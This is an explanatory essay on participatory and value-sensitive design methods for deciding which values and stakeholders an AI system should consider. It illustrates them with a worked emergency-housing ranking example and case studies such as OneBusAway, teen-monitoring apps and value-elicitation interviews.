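# Participatory and value-sensitive design methods for identifying the values an AI system should consider

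## Why values are identified before a system learns

Participatory and value-sensitive design methods involve the people a technology will affect in identifying the values its designers should consider. Designers have used these methods for web browsers, medical devices and city planning software, and more recently for AI. Much research on aligning AI with human values examines how a system can learn the weight people give to safety, privacy or fairness. But someone has to decide which values to include before a system can learn how to weigh them.

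Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics and morality. Privacy is a value in this sense, and so is keeping a child at the same school through a bad year. Whether and how much a value matters depends on the decision context, meaning the task, the people it affects and the institution around it. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, give the example of someone who generally ranks freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic.

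A stakeholder is anyone the system affects. If a tool ranks emergency housing places for families who have lost their home, the caseworker who reads the ranking and the parent who picks from it are direct stakeholders, because they interact with the system or its output. The parent's child is an indirect stakeholder, because the ranking may determine where the child sleeps and goes to school, even though the child never uses it.

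### Identification, estimation and aggregation

Liscio and colleagues divide inferring people's values into three steps. Value identification finds the values relevant to a decision context and produces a value list, which names each value and ideally defines it for that context. Value estimation finds how strongly each person ranks or weighs the values on the list. Value aggregation combines many people's weightings into one or more group weightings. All three steps use people's behaviour, which the paper defines as both what they choose and the reasons they give for choosing it. Liscio and colleagues doubt that software can do this alone, because people are often unaware of their own priorities until they face a concrete case or argue with someone else.

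Researchers have developed several ways to aggregate individuals' value weightings. A utilitarian rule picks the group weighting closest to the majority, while an egalitarian rule picks the one that minimizes the distance to the furthest individual. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) drops the assumption that a society needs a single weighting and computes one for each group. All of these methods start from individuals' weightings of a list of values. If a value is missing from the list, nobody can give it weight, so no aggregation rule can restore it.

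Liscio and colleagues remarked in 2023 that the influence of identification on the later steps was "largely unexplored". Their example shows why this influence deserves attention. Officials consult the public on COVID-19 rules, and the values that software infers for one participant, Amber, seem to differ from everyone else's. The software's inference from Amber's behavior may be wrong, Amber may dispute that the difference exists, or the value list may lack what Amber cares about. In the last case, the designers have to change the list, because collecting more of Amber's choices will not help.

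*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that none of the scheme's three steps covers how well a given decision serves a given value. In the housing tool, someone or something must also determine that a place with a free room tomorrow scores 0.9 on speed. The example below takes such scores as given.

### A housing tool with one value missing

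Suppose the designers of the housing tool listed two values: need (how well a place fits the family's requirements) and speed of placement. Nobody listed keeping children in their school. Two places are free.

| | Need | Speed of placement | Children stay in their school (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Place B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |

The tool multiplies each score by the weight of its value and adds the results. With equal weights on the two listed values, need and speed, A gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85 and B gets 0.75, so A ranks first. If the school is added to the list with a weight of 0.2, and need and speed get 0.4 each, A falls to 0.32 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.68 and B gets 0.32 + 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.80, so B ranks first.

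If need and speed share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once the school's weight passes one eleventh, or about 9 percent, so a weight of 0.2 is more than enough. But with only the two listed values, no choice of positive weights produces the ranking this family wants, with B first, because B ties with A on need and loses on speed. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) makes the same point about robots. The features that designers put into a robot's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, strongly affect which reward functions the robot can learn.

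Estimation goes wrong too, and in a less visible way. Imagine that the tool learns weights from what parents choose, and a parent who holds the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 picks B. A common model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of picking B depend on the difference between the two scores:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of A − score of B))

With two listed values, the need scores cancel, leaving a difference of 0.2 times the weight on speed. Any positive weight on speed then makes B the less likely choice. If weights cannot be negative, the learner's best fit to the parent's choice is a weight of zero, meaning indifference to speed. If they can be negative, the fitted weight will be negative, implying that the parent would prefer to wait. Yet this parent cares about speed exactly as much as about need. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) notes more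 generally that a single act may express several values at once, which makes it hard to infer how important any one of them is.

The mistake affects later decisions. If the same parent is offered two places near the school, one free tomorrow and one free next month, a learner that has set the weight on speed to zero will rank them equally. The mistake also distorts the group weighting. If half the families are like this parent, and the other half have no children and weigh need and speed equally, the true average weights are 0.45 for need, 0.45 for speed and 0.10 for the school. On those weights, B narrowly beats A, 0.775 to 0.765. But the learner has given the parents a weight of 1 on need and 0 on speed, so its averages are 0.75 for need and 0.25 for speed. It ranks A ahead, 0.825 to 0.775, and its average weight for speed is roughly half the true one.

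Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used a Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose between two train routes nine times. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter gap between trains. Where a route did better on only one of these, they left the comfort ranking to be learned by the model. When they fitted one set of weights to everybody, comfort received almost all the weight. They suspect that this happened because the model could fit comfort to people's choices in the 28 percent of cases where its definition was left open. If so, comfort, the most loosely defined value, absorbed whatever else was driving people's choices, and a reader of the weights would have wrongly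 concluded that Swiss travellers care little about time or money. When the researchers fitted separate weights to three groups, one group favoured time and another favoured cost.

A learning system can sometimes detect that its list of features is too short. The robot in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) models people as choosing an option with probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the option's score on the features the robot already has and β measures how closely people's choices follow that score. If the estimate of β drops below a threshold, the robot stops adjusting its weights and tries to learn a new feature. The housing tool might detect its error in this way, because no single weight on speed can explain the choices of a parent who picks the slower place when a school is at stake and the faster one when it is not.

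That helps only partly, because a parent choosing in a hurry would also produce a low β, and β does not show what is missing. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) deals with the next stage, how a robot should clarify features that its training data left underspecified, and assumes that a set of candidate features already exists. The candidates may come from a designer, a learning algorithm or a language model that has read a description of the task. A language model asked about emergency housing might well suggest schooling, but it would probably suggest many other things too, and somebody would have to decide which of them belong. Liscio (2024), in *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, argues that a large group of human stakeholders should judge relevance, while software does the preliminary sorting.

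### Do models trained on preferences need a list?

One objection is that today's language models never receive a list of values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores from it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers use this method because the ethical nuances of a good answer are hard to write out explicitly. On this view, the school would show up in parents' choices whether or not anyone had a name for it.

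The Swiss train data give the objection some support. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also trained a network on the travellers' choices alone, without specifying any values. It agreed with about 96 percent of the choices, against 84.5 percent for their best model with three values and three groups of travellers. On these figures, anyone who only wants to predict which train people will take has little reason to draw up a list of values. But nobody can say what the network's scores stand for. When the researchers checked it against their definitions of time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort, it ordered pairs of routes correctly about half the time or less, which is no better than chance.

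A more basic problem with the objection is that preference data contain only what the people who collected them made it possible to express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who tell a chatbot about a loss. Some would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model that drafts the candidate answers hardly ever drafts a religious one, nobody gets to choose it, and the data won't show the difference. Similarly, parents who only compare places at the same distance from the school cannot reveal that they care about that distance, however many comparisons they make.

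Zhang and colleagues then measured the effect by surveying 15,000 people in five countries on 60 everyday prompts, offering answers that differed along known dimensions, such as traditional versus secular values. They also collected 21 language models' answers to the same prompts. The models' English answers matched 41 percent of people's preferences. Four answers sampled from a model included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time, and standard training methods could not learn a preference for traditional answers from data of this kind.

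To narrow the gap, the researchers asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", without naming any values in the prompt. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent. This partly supports the objection, because it shows that varied cases can replace some of what a list of values provides. But the researchers could only see the gap, and check that they had narrowed it, because earlier analysis of the World Values Survey had given them named dimensions to test for.

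The raters and the wording of the question also matter. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people answer questions on which they have no settled opinion and interpret the same question differently. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, leaves open whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

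These decisions affect which values appear in the data. *Value Imprint* (2024), an audit of RLHF datasets, found many examples of information seeking and of wisdom and knowledge, but relatively few of prosocial or pro-democratic values. That imbalance need not have been intentional. Whoever recruits the raters, words the question and picks the cases is already identifying some values. Developers who do this without listing the values have no list to show the people who were left out.

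### Where the methods come from

Participatory design, in which the people a system affects take part in designing it, grew out of Scandinavian trade unions. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, trace it to a project that the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union ran from 1971 to 1973 to work out a workers' position on new technology. The project produced technology agreements, textbooks and training programmes. Similar projects followed in Sweden (DEMOS, 1975 to 1979) and Denmark (DUE, 1977 to 1980), all committed to what Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, calls industrial democracy, the idea that workers should have a say in the systems that change their work. When the unions found that they also needed technology of their own, researchers and the Nordic Graphical Union started UTOPIA (1981 to 1984), where newspaper workers tried out page make-up on mock-ups, with paper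 boxes standing in for the mouse and the laser printer. The supplier ran out of money before it had a commercial product. Bjerknes and Bratteteig's more serious complaint is that UTOPIA served the graphical workers at the expense of others in the composing room, including the women who typed up the journalists' copy.

Value sensitive design (VSD) dates from the mid-1990s and is based mainly at the University of Washington. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning trace its concerns about computing to Norbert Wiener in the 1950s and credit participatory design as one of its sources. They wanted VSD to be broader than participatory design, which had concentrated on the workplace and on democratic values. VSD also covers homes, schools, commerce and public life, and it considers any value, especially one with moral weight. It also asks designers to consider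 indirect stakeholders, whom they often overlook.

Designers using VSD go back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, they work out by analysis who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake, and what each value means. In empirical investigations, they study the people concerned through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In technical investigations, they either examine which values an existing design helps or hinders, or build a design that supports the values they have chosen.

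An early project on web cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors, combined conceptual, technical and empirical investigations. The team began by breaking informed consent into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then examined how well Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had met those criteria since 1995, and found that in 1999 both browsers still accepted every cookie by default without telling a new user. Next they modified the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar showed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise. Evaluations during this work showed that people who face too many requests for consent stop reading them and accept or refuse by rote, a problem the conceptual analysis had missed. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to its definition of informed consent.

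## Deciding who has a stake in the system

The cookie project began with an obvious stakeholder, the person using the browser. Indirect stakeholders are easier to miss, and a designer who talks only to users may never learn what those others care about. VSD projects therefore usually begin with a stakeholder analysis. The designers list the groups a system may affect, write down how each could gain or lose, and justify whom they include and leave out. Friedman and colleagues call this last step legitimation.

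### How a stakeholder analysis works

Friedman and colleagues advise designers to identify direct and indirect stakeholders by analysis first, then correct the list against what they learn in the field. Direct stakeholders are usually easy to find, but indirect effects can spread widely, so designers should list as many indirect groups as they can and cut the list afterwards. *Methods*, a teaching chapter from the University of Washington, describes two common kinds of indirect stakeholder. A bystander encounters a technology unexpectedly, like a commuter who ends up in a street photographer's picture. A data subject is someone about whom a system collects data, such as a driver who passes an automatic licence plate reader. The chapter also counts stakeholders that designers cannot interview, including rivers, killer whales and, in some projects, historic buildings.

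People can move between the direct and indirect roles. In the chapter's main example, doctors, nurses and insurers can open a patient's electronic health record but the patient cannot, so the patient is an indirect stakeholder, even though an error in the record could lead to the wrong treatment. If the designers give patients access, the patients become direct stakeholders, while their relatives remain indirect. Some people hold both roles at once. Urban planners may use UrbanSim, a simulation of land use and transport, to evaluate plans for the city they live in. Friedman and colleagues suggest defining each group clearly enough to place awkward cases like this one.

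For each group, the designers then record possible benefits and harms, including those to society and the environment. Some stakeholders cannot easily speak for themselves because of their age or health, or because the technology is too unfamiliar to them. Someone from their group should represent them, or an advocate if no one in the group can.

The designers then narrow the list of stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues would give priority to indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly, particularly where a moral issue is involved, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. The designers should have an analytic or empirical reason for including a group, and their reasons for leaving a group out can matter just as much. Workers on an assembly line, for example, may have little control over a system and something to lose by criticizing it. If the project has openly committed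 to certain values, the designers can cite those values as grounds for including such workers. They still have to find individuals to speak for each group.

For the emergency housing tool, a first pass might look like this:

| Stakeholder | Role | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Direct | Less time spent searching | Blame for a ranking the tool produced | Include: works with the ranking every day |
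| Parent | Direct | A faster offer | A place that does not fit the family | Include: picks from the ranking and lives with the result |
| Child | Indirect | Fewer nights without a home | A change of school | Include, through an advocate if very young: strong effect, no say in the choice |
| Teachers at the child's school | Indirect | Pupils who stay | Pupils who leave mid-year | Leave out at first: smaller effect, which parents can partly describe |
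| Hotel owner whom the council pays by the night | Indirect | More nights sold if families wait | Empty rooms if they do not | Leave out of the interviews but keep on record: gains from delay |

Writing down what a child could lose reveals the value missing from the original tool, which is keeping children in their school. The decisions in the last column are debatable. Another team might interview the teachers first, because they have watched many children leave mid-year and any one parent has seen it happen once or twice. The table gives a reason for each decision, so that team can see what it disagrees with.

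### Bus drivers and the friends of monitored teenagers

The team behind OneBusAway, an app that tells bus riders in the Seattle area when the next bus will arrive, used stakeholder analysis to decide what to build next. More than 40,000 people a week were using the app, but Watkins (2011) admits in *Using Technology to Revolutionize Public Transportation* that its tools were based almost entirely on the developers' own experience as riders, and that the developers represented only a few types of rider. The team listed riders of different ages and incomes, riders with no alternative to the bus, blind and deaf riders, and riders with bicycles or pushchairs. It also listed indirect stakeholders, including people who don't ride, transit staff from drivers to dispatchers, local businesses and elected officials.

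Drivers do not need an app for riders, but the team found two ways in which new features could harm them. Riders might like to know whether a bus still has room for a wheelchair or a bicycle, but if the driver has to enter that information, it takes attention away from the road. Riders would also like to know how punctual a bus usually is, but publishing this could expose each driver's record. The first feature conflicts with drivers' safety and the second with their privacy. The team also found a conflict among riders. If riders reported the free spaces themselves, some might falsely report that the wheelchair spaces were full so that their own bus would make a shorter stop.

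Until then the researchers had only reasoned about drivers' views, so Watkins, Borning and colleagues (2013) surveyed 253 bus operators for *Attitudes of bus operators towards real-time transit information tools*. On two questions, 93 and 91 percent were positive or neutral about giving riders real-time information. The most popular new ideas were tools for blind and deaf-blind riders (89 percent in favour) and a way to report problems such as graffiti or broken parts (88 percent). The least popular were applications showing past performance (66 percent) and how full a bus is (61 percent). These were the kinds of information that had worried the team, though most drivers favoured even those. The earlier analysis had identified the sensitive features, but someone relying on it alone could easily have overestimated the drivers' resistance.

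A study of phone apps that let parents keep track of their teenagers approached indirect stakeholders differently, by asking participants to switch roles. Czeskis, Dermendjieva and colleagues (2010), in *Parenting from the Pocket*, point out that such an app may also monitor the teenager's friends without their knowledge. They interviewed 18 people, nine teenagers and their parents. A participant might answer first as the parent of a teenager who uses the app, and then as the parent of a teenager whose friend's parent uses it. In the second role, the app may still collect information about the participant's child, but another family has decided to use it.

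Participants' answers differed significantly depending on whether the information concerned a teenager's inner state, such as mood, or something external, such as location. Their answers also depended on whether the situation was an emergency and whether the teenager would be notified. Czeskis and colleagues advised designers, among other things, to consider teenagers in abusive households and to avoid sending false alarms to emergency responders.

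Switching roles gives designers a second perspective without recruiting more people, but participants are still imagining that perspective. A parent who pictures another family's app probably pictures a family much like their own, and a teenager with an abusive parent is unlikely to come to an interview with that parent and describe the problem. To learn about people in such situations, designers need other informants, such as advocates.

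### A prison owner and an alien legislator

An analysis that includes drivers, friends and emergency responders has no obvious stopping point, and VSD researchers have acknowledged that in theory everyone on the planet could be an indirect stakeholder. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) argues that VSD's definition of a stakeholder is too broad in one respect and too narrow in another. The paper applies the definition to imagined cases, reasons step by step from each, and treats an absurd conclusion as a sign that the definition is flawed.

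Their example is a tool that predicts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which judges use in sentencing. They summarize VSD in two premises:

1. A person is a stakeholder if and only if the person interacts with the tool or the tool affects them.
2. Designers should value a person's perspective if and only if the person is a stakeholder.

A judge interacts with the tool, so designers should value the judge's perspective. The tool also affects the owner of a for-profit prison, who earns more if it overestimates the risk of reoffending and courts send more people to prison as a result. By the second premise, designers should therefore value the owner's perspective too. Ajmani and colleagues find this inconceivable, given the harm that the pursuit of profit has done in prisons. They object that the definition gives designers no grounds for excluding prison owners, though they don't expect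 designers to start inviting them to workshops.

A legislator poses the opposite problem. Legislators will never use the tool, and Ajmani and colleagues assume that it will hardly affect them. One could reply that voters may punish a legislator for a bad tool, but that would not apply to a legislator elected for life. One could also reply that any legislator might end up as a defendant, but so might anyone, and a corrupt legislator would then have a bigger stake than an honest one. To avoid such replies, they introduce a "divine alien legislator", whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected but who lives light-years away, is indifferent to what happens here, and cannot be affected by any system on Earth. On the two premises, this legislator is not a stakeholder, though many people would say that an elected lawmaker should have a say.

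The argument about the prison owner depends on whether valuing someone's perspective means hearing the person or giving their interests weight in the design. There is a good case for at least finding out what the owner wants. Designers who know that somebody profits when the tool errs towards prison have a reason to check for that error, just as including the hotel owner in the housing table alerts them to a party that gains from delay. Designers can deliberately weigh an interest, or guard against it, only if they have recorded it, but listing the owner as a stakeholder does not commit them to giving the owner's profits any weight.

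VSD also addresses exclusion more fully than the two premises suggest. Legitimation covers the groups left out as well, so a team could exclude the prison owner and explain why. Ajmani and colleagues know that VSD leaves the choice of "key" stakeholders to the researcher, and they worry about that discretion. They have a point, because VSD prioritizes groups mainly by how strongly a system affects them, and by that measure someone whose income depends on sentencing ranks high. The rule for setting priorities also mentions moral issues but does not specify whose interests raise one, so designers must give reasons without being told what makes a reason good.

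The argument about the legislator is weaker. It depends on the "only if" half of the second premise, that designers should value only stakeholders' perspectives. Friedman and colleagues ask designers to seek out stakeholders and justify the selection, but this does not stop designers from consulting anyone else. Designers often take advice from lawyers or statisticians whom the system will never affect. VSD teams have also included politicians, as the OneBusAway list shows. The alien is still useful for separating two grounds for having a say: being affected by a system, which VSD's definition covers, and having the authority to make decisions about it, which the definition does not cover.

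### Legitimacy, power and priority

Ajmani and colleagues propose two changes to the definition and test each on the same tool. One restricts the definition to legitimate stakeholders and draws on management research. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) uses power, legitimacy and urgency to identify a firm's stakeholders and predict how much priority its managers will give them. A researcher who needs data on the tool before a paper deadline has urgency but neither power nor legitimacy, and so would rank low.

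Ajmani and colleagues choose legitimacy from these three attributes. Following the organizational scholar Phillips, they consider a person a legitimate stakeholder, whose perspective designers should value, if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to that person. They assume that the tool owes the prison owner nothing beyond what it owes everybody, so the owner is not a legitimate stakeholder, but the alien, whom people elected to make policy, is.

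But the formal proof that the alien is a legitimate stakeholder has a gap. A legitimate stakeholder is defined there as someone to whom the tool has an obligation, and one premise is that the people legitimately elected the alien to make policy. No premise establishes that the tool has any obligation to elected lawmakers. The gap is easy to miss because "legitimate" can mean either holding an office rightfully or being owed something. An extra premise could fill it, for instance that whoever runs a public system must account for it to the officials elected to regulate it. Many people would accept that premise, but it is a political claim that needs its own defence. Even then, a duty to answer to a lawmaker is different from a duty to design around the lawmaker's values.

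Excluding the prison owner also rests on an assumption about whose obligations count. Software cannot owe anybody anything, so the obligation must belong to the developer, the court or the state. For-profit prisons commonly operate under government contracts, so if the state's obligations count, the owner may pass the test on contractual grounds. The hotel owner in the housing example, who has a contract with the council, would certainly pass.

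A test of who has a stake could also wrongly exclude the defendant if it sets aside what everyone is owed, since fair treatment is arguably owed to everyone. One could answer that the defendant should count because a court has special duties to the person it is sentencing. It is harder to identify such duties to the defendant's children, or to someone a released offender might harm.

Using all three of Mitchell's attributes (power, legitimacy and urgency) would not help. According to Ajmani and colleagues, the scheme counts anyone with at least one attribute as a stakeholder, so it would again include a prison owner with political influence. A homeless child, whose claim is urgent and legitimate, would get lower priority for having no power. The scheme may fairly describe whom managers notice, but designers who want to know whom they ought to consider have to use it selectively.

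The other repair keeps VSD's definition of stakeholders but adds a rule about whose views take priority. The rule comes from work applying critical race theory to computing, which holds that researchers must prioritize the perspectives of systemically marginalized or vulnerable people. Ajmani and colleagues apply it to a previously convicted person from a racial minority whose views conflict with the prison owner's. Both are stakeholders, but the convicted person takes priority. The example resembles the real case of COMPAS, a risk assessment system used in Wisconsin courts. According to a 2016 audit the paper cites, COMPAS disproportionately predicted future crime along racial lines.

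This seems the better fix, because it keeps the owner's interest on record and addresses how much it should count. But it helps less when both sides are marginalized. A convicted person and a victim of crime may come from the same poor neighbourhood, and nearly every family using the housing tool is vulnerable in some way. The rule also ranks only the people someone has already thought to list.

### People who contribute to AI without a contract

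Ajmani and colleagues themselves warn that thought experiments cannot tell designers what stakeholders think. An earlier interview study, *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025), looked at a group that stakeholder lists for AI systems often omit. It defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one, such as someone whose forum posts end up in a language model's training data. VSD distinguishes direct from indirect stakeholders by who uses a system, whereas this definition depends on contracts and draws attention to the people whose work goes into a system before anyone uses it.

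The study team interviewed 12 people: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers (people who write, label or moderate data). The team recruited through researchers' Slack groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderator forums, and chose participants so that each group had enough representation and expertise. Everyone had been active in their role within the past two years. The interviews lasted about an hour and covered people's experience with AI, their frustrations and what they would like participation to look like. The team checked its interpretations with participants during the interviews, then coded the transcripts and compared themes across the groups.

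They analysed the results using three conditions for meaningful participation, each of which depends on the one before. People need to be informed, to consent, and to have agency, meaning some capacity to shape the outcome. They also created three composite figures from the interviews: the reluctant data contributor, the unsupported activist and the well-intentioned practitioner.

Sabrina (all names are pseudonyms) is a reluctant contributor. She volunteers as a moderator for an online community and knows that language models train on the platform's data, but she can withdraw only by leaving a community she cares about. Fiona, a paid content moderator, did not realize that her work was training an AI system. She agreed to the job after seeing sample material, and then had to moderate gruesome videos of the war in her home country. Katie labelled images for pay until a task involving photographs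 of border crossings made her wonder what the labels were for. She stopped, and later became an activist for data workers. Falen, who labels therapy sessions for a mental health company, has had a better experience. She supports the company's purpose and can turn down sessions that are too distressing.

The practitioners wanted to do right by such people but struggled because there were so many of them. Maddie, a researcher, can explain a study to its participants but sees no way to get consent from everyone whose writing is in a public dataset. She writes articles for the general public instead, which can feel "hollow" to her. Sabrina, also a researcher, thinks platforms already know how to ask for consent but have no incentive to do it.

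Twelve interviews can show that these situations occur but not how common they are. Participants came from networks of people already interested in AI or moderation, so most of what the study reports about people unaware that their data trains AI comes from others. The researchers also started from the three conditions, so it is unsurprising that the frustrations fit them. They describe themselves as well-intentioned practitioners too, and acknowledge that they have benefited from the loose consent practices they criticize.

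Even so, the study suggests adding a row to the housing table for people whose words or histories were used to build the tool. Suppose the tool learned to score places from ten years of caseworkers' notes. The caseworkers may have left long ago, and the families they described may have had homes for years. Neither group will use the tool, and its rankings may never affect them, but they could still object to this use of their words and histories. Under VSD's definition, they count as stakeholders only if designers treat the use of the notes as an effect of the system. The legitimacy test from the 2026 paper does not settle the matter either. Without a contract, these people qualify only if the tool's makers have a moral obligation to them, and Sabrina and the platforms disagree about whether such an obligation exists.

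## Drawing out values through interviews, stories and workshops

Once designers have decided whose values to consider, they have to find out what those values are. Friedman and colleagues usually prefer to ask about something concrete, such as an imagined situation, an everyday event or something the person has just done. They see some merit in asking about values directly, because people get to define the subject in their own terms, but they warn that people have ideas about privacy or trust that they cannot directly reflect on. Most VSD methods for elicitation, or drawing out what people value, supply something concrete to ask about.

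### Why values are hard to name

In *Elicitation of situated values*, Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues (2011) asked six people about their values in three ways and compared the answers. For a week, the participants photographed things that mattered to them, at least five at work and five in their free time, and tagged the photos online with values. They then filled in the Portrait Value Questionnaire, a standard psychological instrument. Respondents rate how similar they are to imaginary people, such as a man who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and their answers give scores on ten general values, including security and achievement. The next day, each participant went through the photos with a researcher and explained why they had taken them.

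The participants talked easily about particular things they cared about at work, such as their colleagues. They found it harder to link those things to a value, and some could not do it. Two gave up on short tags and wrote whole sentences. Four of the six found the questionnaire difficult. One of them said the first sentence of a description often fitted her but the rest did not.

The photographs revealed things that would not have been on any questionnaire. A senior manager had photographed a traffic jam, because sitting alone in the car with music was a rare chance to relax. Another man had recently started a business and needed clients, but had refused two contracts that did not fit his philosophy.

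Most of the values from the questionnaire also came up in the tags and interviews, but the results did not always match. Four people scored fairly high on universalism, which covers tolerance and concern for everyone's welfare, but only one hinted at it when talking about his life. The senior manager spoke at length about results and recognition but did not score high on achievement.

These gaps do not show which method was right. Someone might care about tolerance but not photograph it in an ordinary week, or might tick it because it sounds good. The researchers also decided which tag matched which general value (they counted work-life balance as self-direction, for example), so some of the agreement and disagreement may result from those choices. The study had six participants, so it is better evidence for combining methods than for ranking them, and Pommeranz and colleagues conclude much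 the same.

Few participants in the photo interviews mentioned trade-offs, which is a weakness for design. One exception was a man who had given up a 20-minute journey to work for a job he would enjoy more. Designers of the housing tool need to hear about choices like his, because almost every parent values both speed and schooling, and such choices show which matters more when they can't have both.

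### Asking whether something is all right

In a value-oriented interview, the interviewer describes a feature of a technology, asks whether it is "all right or not all right", and then asks why. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an older person who dislikes a video system that would let relatives check on the home. When asked why, the person says that the family may know there are visitors but not who they are. When asked why again, the person says there might be a new friend, who is none of the family's business. The first answer reveals a tension between privacy and not wanting the family to worry, and the second gives a much better idea of what privacy means in this home.

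If the interviewer already knows about a tension, they can describe two people who resolve it differently and ask which of them the participant is closer to. They can also vary the scale of a feature, or how closely it affects the participant, and see where the answer changes. In a study of online public records, researchers asked how comfortable people were with searches by state, city, postcode and so on, down to a person's full name. In another study, researchers asked teenagers about copying software, varying the number of copies and whether they were for personal use, friends or sale. Designers learn much more from someone who accepts a search by city but rejects one by address than from someone who says that privacy is important.

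An interview with a parent about the emergency housing tool might use all of these techniques. The answers here are invented.

| Question | Parent's answer | Value it points to |
|---|---|---|
| The tool puts a place across the city first, because it is free tomorrow. Is that all right or not all right? | Not all right. My son would have to change schools. | Keeping the child in his school |
| Why does that matter? | It would be his third school in two years, and there's a teacher here he finally talks to. | Stability, and an adult the child trusts |
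| How long a journey to school would be all right: 15 minutes, half an hour, an hour? | Half an hour. Any longer and I'd be late for work. | Keeping the parent's job |
| Some parents would take the first free room. Others would stay in a hotel for two more weeks to be near the school. Which are you closer to? | I'd wait, if someone promised me it wouldn't turn into two months. | Speed, and a date the family can rely on |
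| Is it all right for the tool to use your son's school record? | No. They suspended him last year, and that's nobody's business here. | Privacy |

The parent never uses the words "stability" or "privacy", so researchers still have to code the answers into a list. But the first answer supplies the value that the original tool lacked, and the second affects how the designers should define it. If the boy mainly needs that teacher, a tool that gives full marks for "same school" will overrate the school when the teacher leaves. The third answer raises the parent's job, which nobody had asked about. The fourth corrects an error in the earlier example, where a learner that saw only the parent's choice of the slower place inferred that speed did not matter.

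The wording of the questions can easily spoil such an interview. The first question mentions distance and timing but not the school, so the parent raises it herself. If the interviewer had asked whether she would like her son to stay at his school, she would almost certainly have said yes, as would nearly every other parent. Her answer about the school record is weaker evidence than her first answer because the interviewer chose that subject.

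Designers can also steer an interview without noticing if they arrive with a list of values in mind. Pommeranz and colleagues worry about this in VSD, where the conceptual work often comes first. One of them was working on a system to detect falls in nursing homes. The project team had identified privacy as a value, so they replaced the camera picture with a virtual model of the room. But they had overlooked the moral burden on relatives, who could now watch the person at any hour.

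Another problem is that the parent's answers are hypothetical. She can say "I'd wait" in an interview without having to wait, but two weeks in a hotel room with a child may change her mind. She may also misunderstand the tool. If she says "not all right" because she thinks that a caseworker chose the order, or that the tool already knows where her son goes to school, she is objecting to something the designers are not building. The interviewer can explain the tool, but dwelling on its benefits or its mistakes will influence what she says next.

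### Stories by designers and stories by homeless young people

A value scenario is a short story about people living with a technology. It shows someone using a feature, as an ordinary design scenario does, but it also covers indirect stakeholders, widespread use and effects that take months or years to appear.

Designers first wrote these stories for themselves. The team that studied phone apps for monitoring teenagers wrote about 20 of them before designing its interviews, and Friedman and colleagues reprint one. Paul is raising his 14-year-old son, Ben, alone. A colleague tells him that any parent who doesn't use a tracking app is negligent, and he eventually installs one on Ben's phone in secret. He finds nothing to worry about, but he learns a lot about Ben's best friend and wonders whether he should tell the friend's parents. Then Ben catches him looking at the app's website, and their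 relationship never quite recovers. The story includes an indirect stakeholder, the friend, and a slow change in what people expect of a good parent.

Woelfer, Iverson and colleagues (2011), in *Improving the Safety of Homeless Young People with Mobile Phones*, asked participants to write the scenarios instead. They worked with 43 people in a Seattle neighbourhood: 19 homeless young people, 18 community members, four staff of local services and two university police officers. They asked everyone to write a story about how a mobile phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. The researchers did not define safety, to see what participants took it to mean. They accepted true and invented stories, so that people could disguise facts that might get them into trouble.

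The stories averaged 44 words. About half had roughly the same plot, in which something bad happens and the person phones for help. Others contained ideas a designer would be unlikely to think of. One young woman wrote that a "weirdo" is less likely to stop for a hitchhiker who is holding a phone to her ear, which means the phone can protect her even if she isn't talking to anyone. A young man wanted to record police officers who harassed him. Another rejected the premise that phones keep people safe, writing that someone who reports a crime may get beaten up later for snitching.

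Some writers seem to have used fiction to disguise their subject. One retold "The Three Little Pigs" with the pigs using a phone to warn each other about the big bad wolf. Another plainly described friends phoning to say that "the boys" were on their way, which gave him time to hide his cannabis. Woelfer and colleagues read both as stories about warning people that the police are coming.

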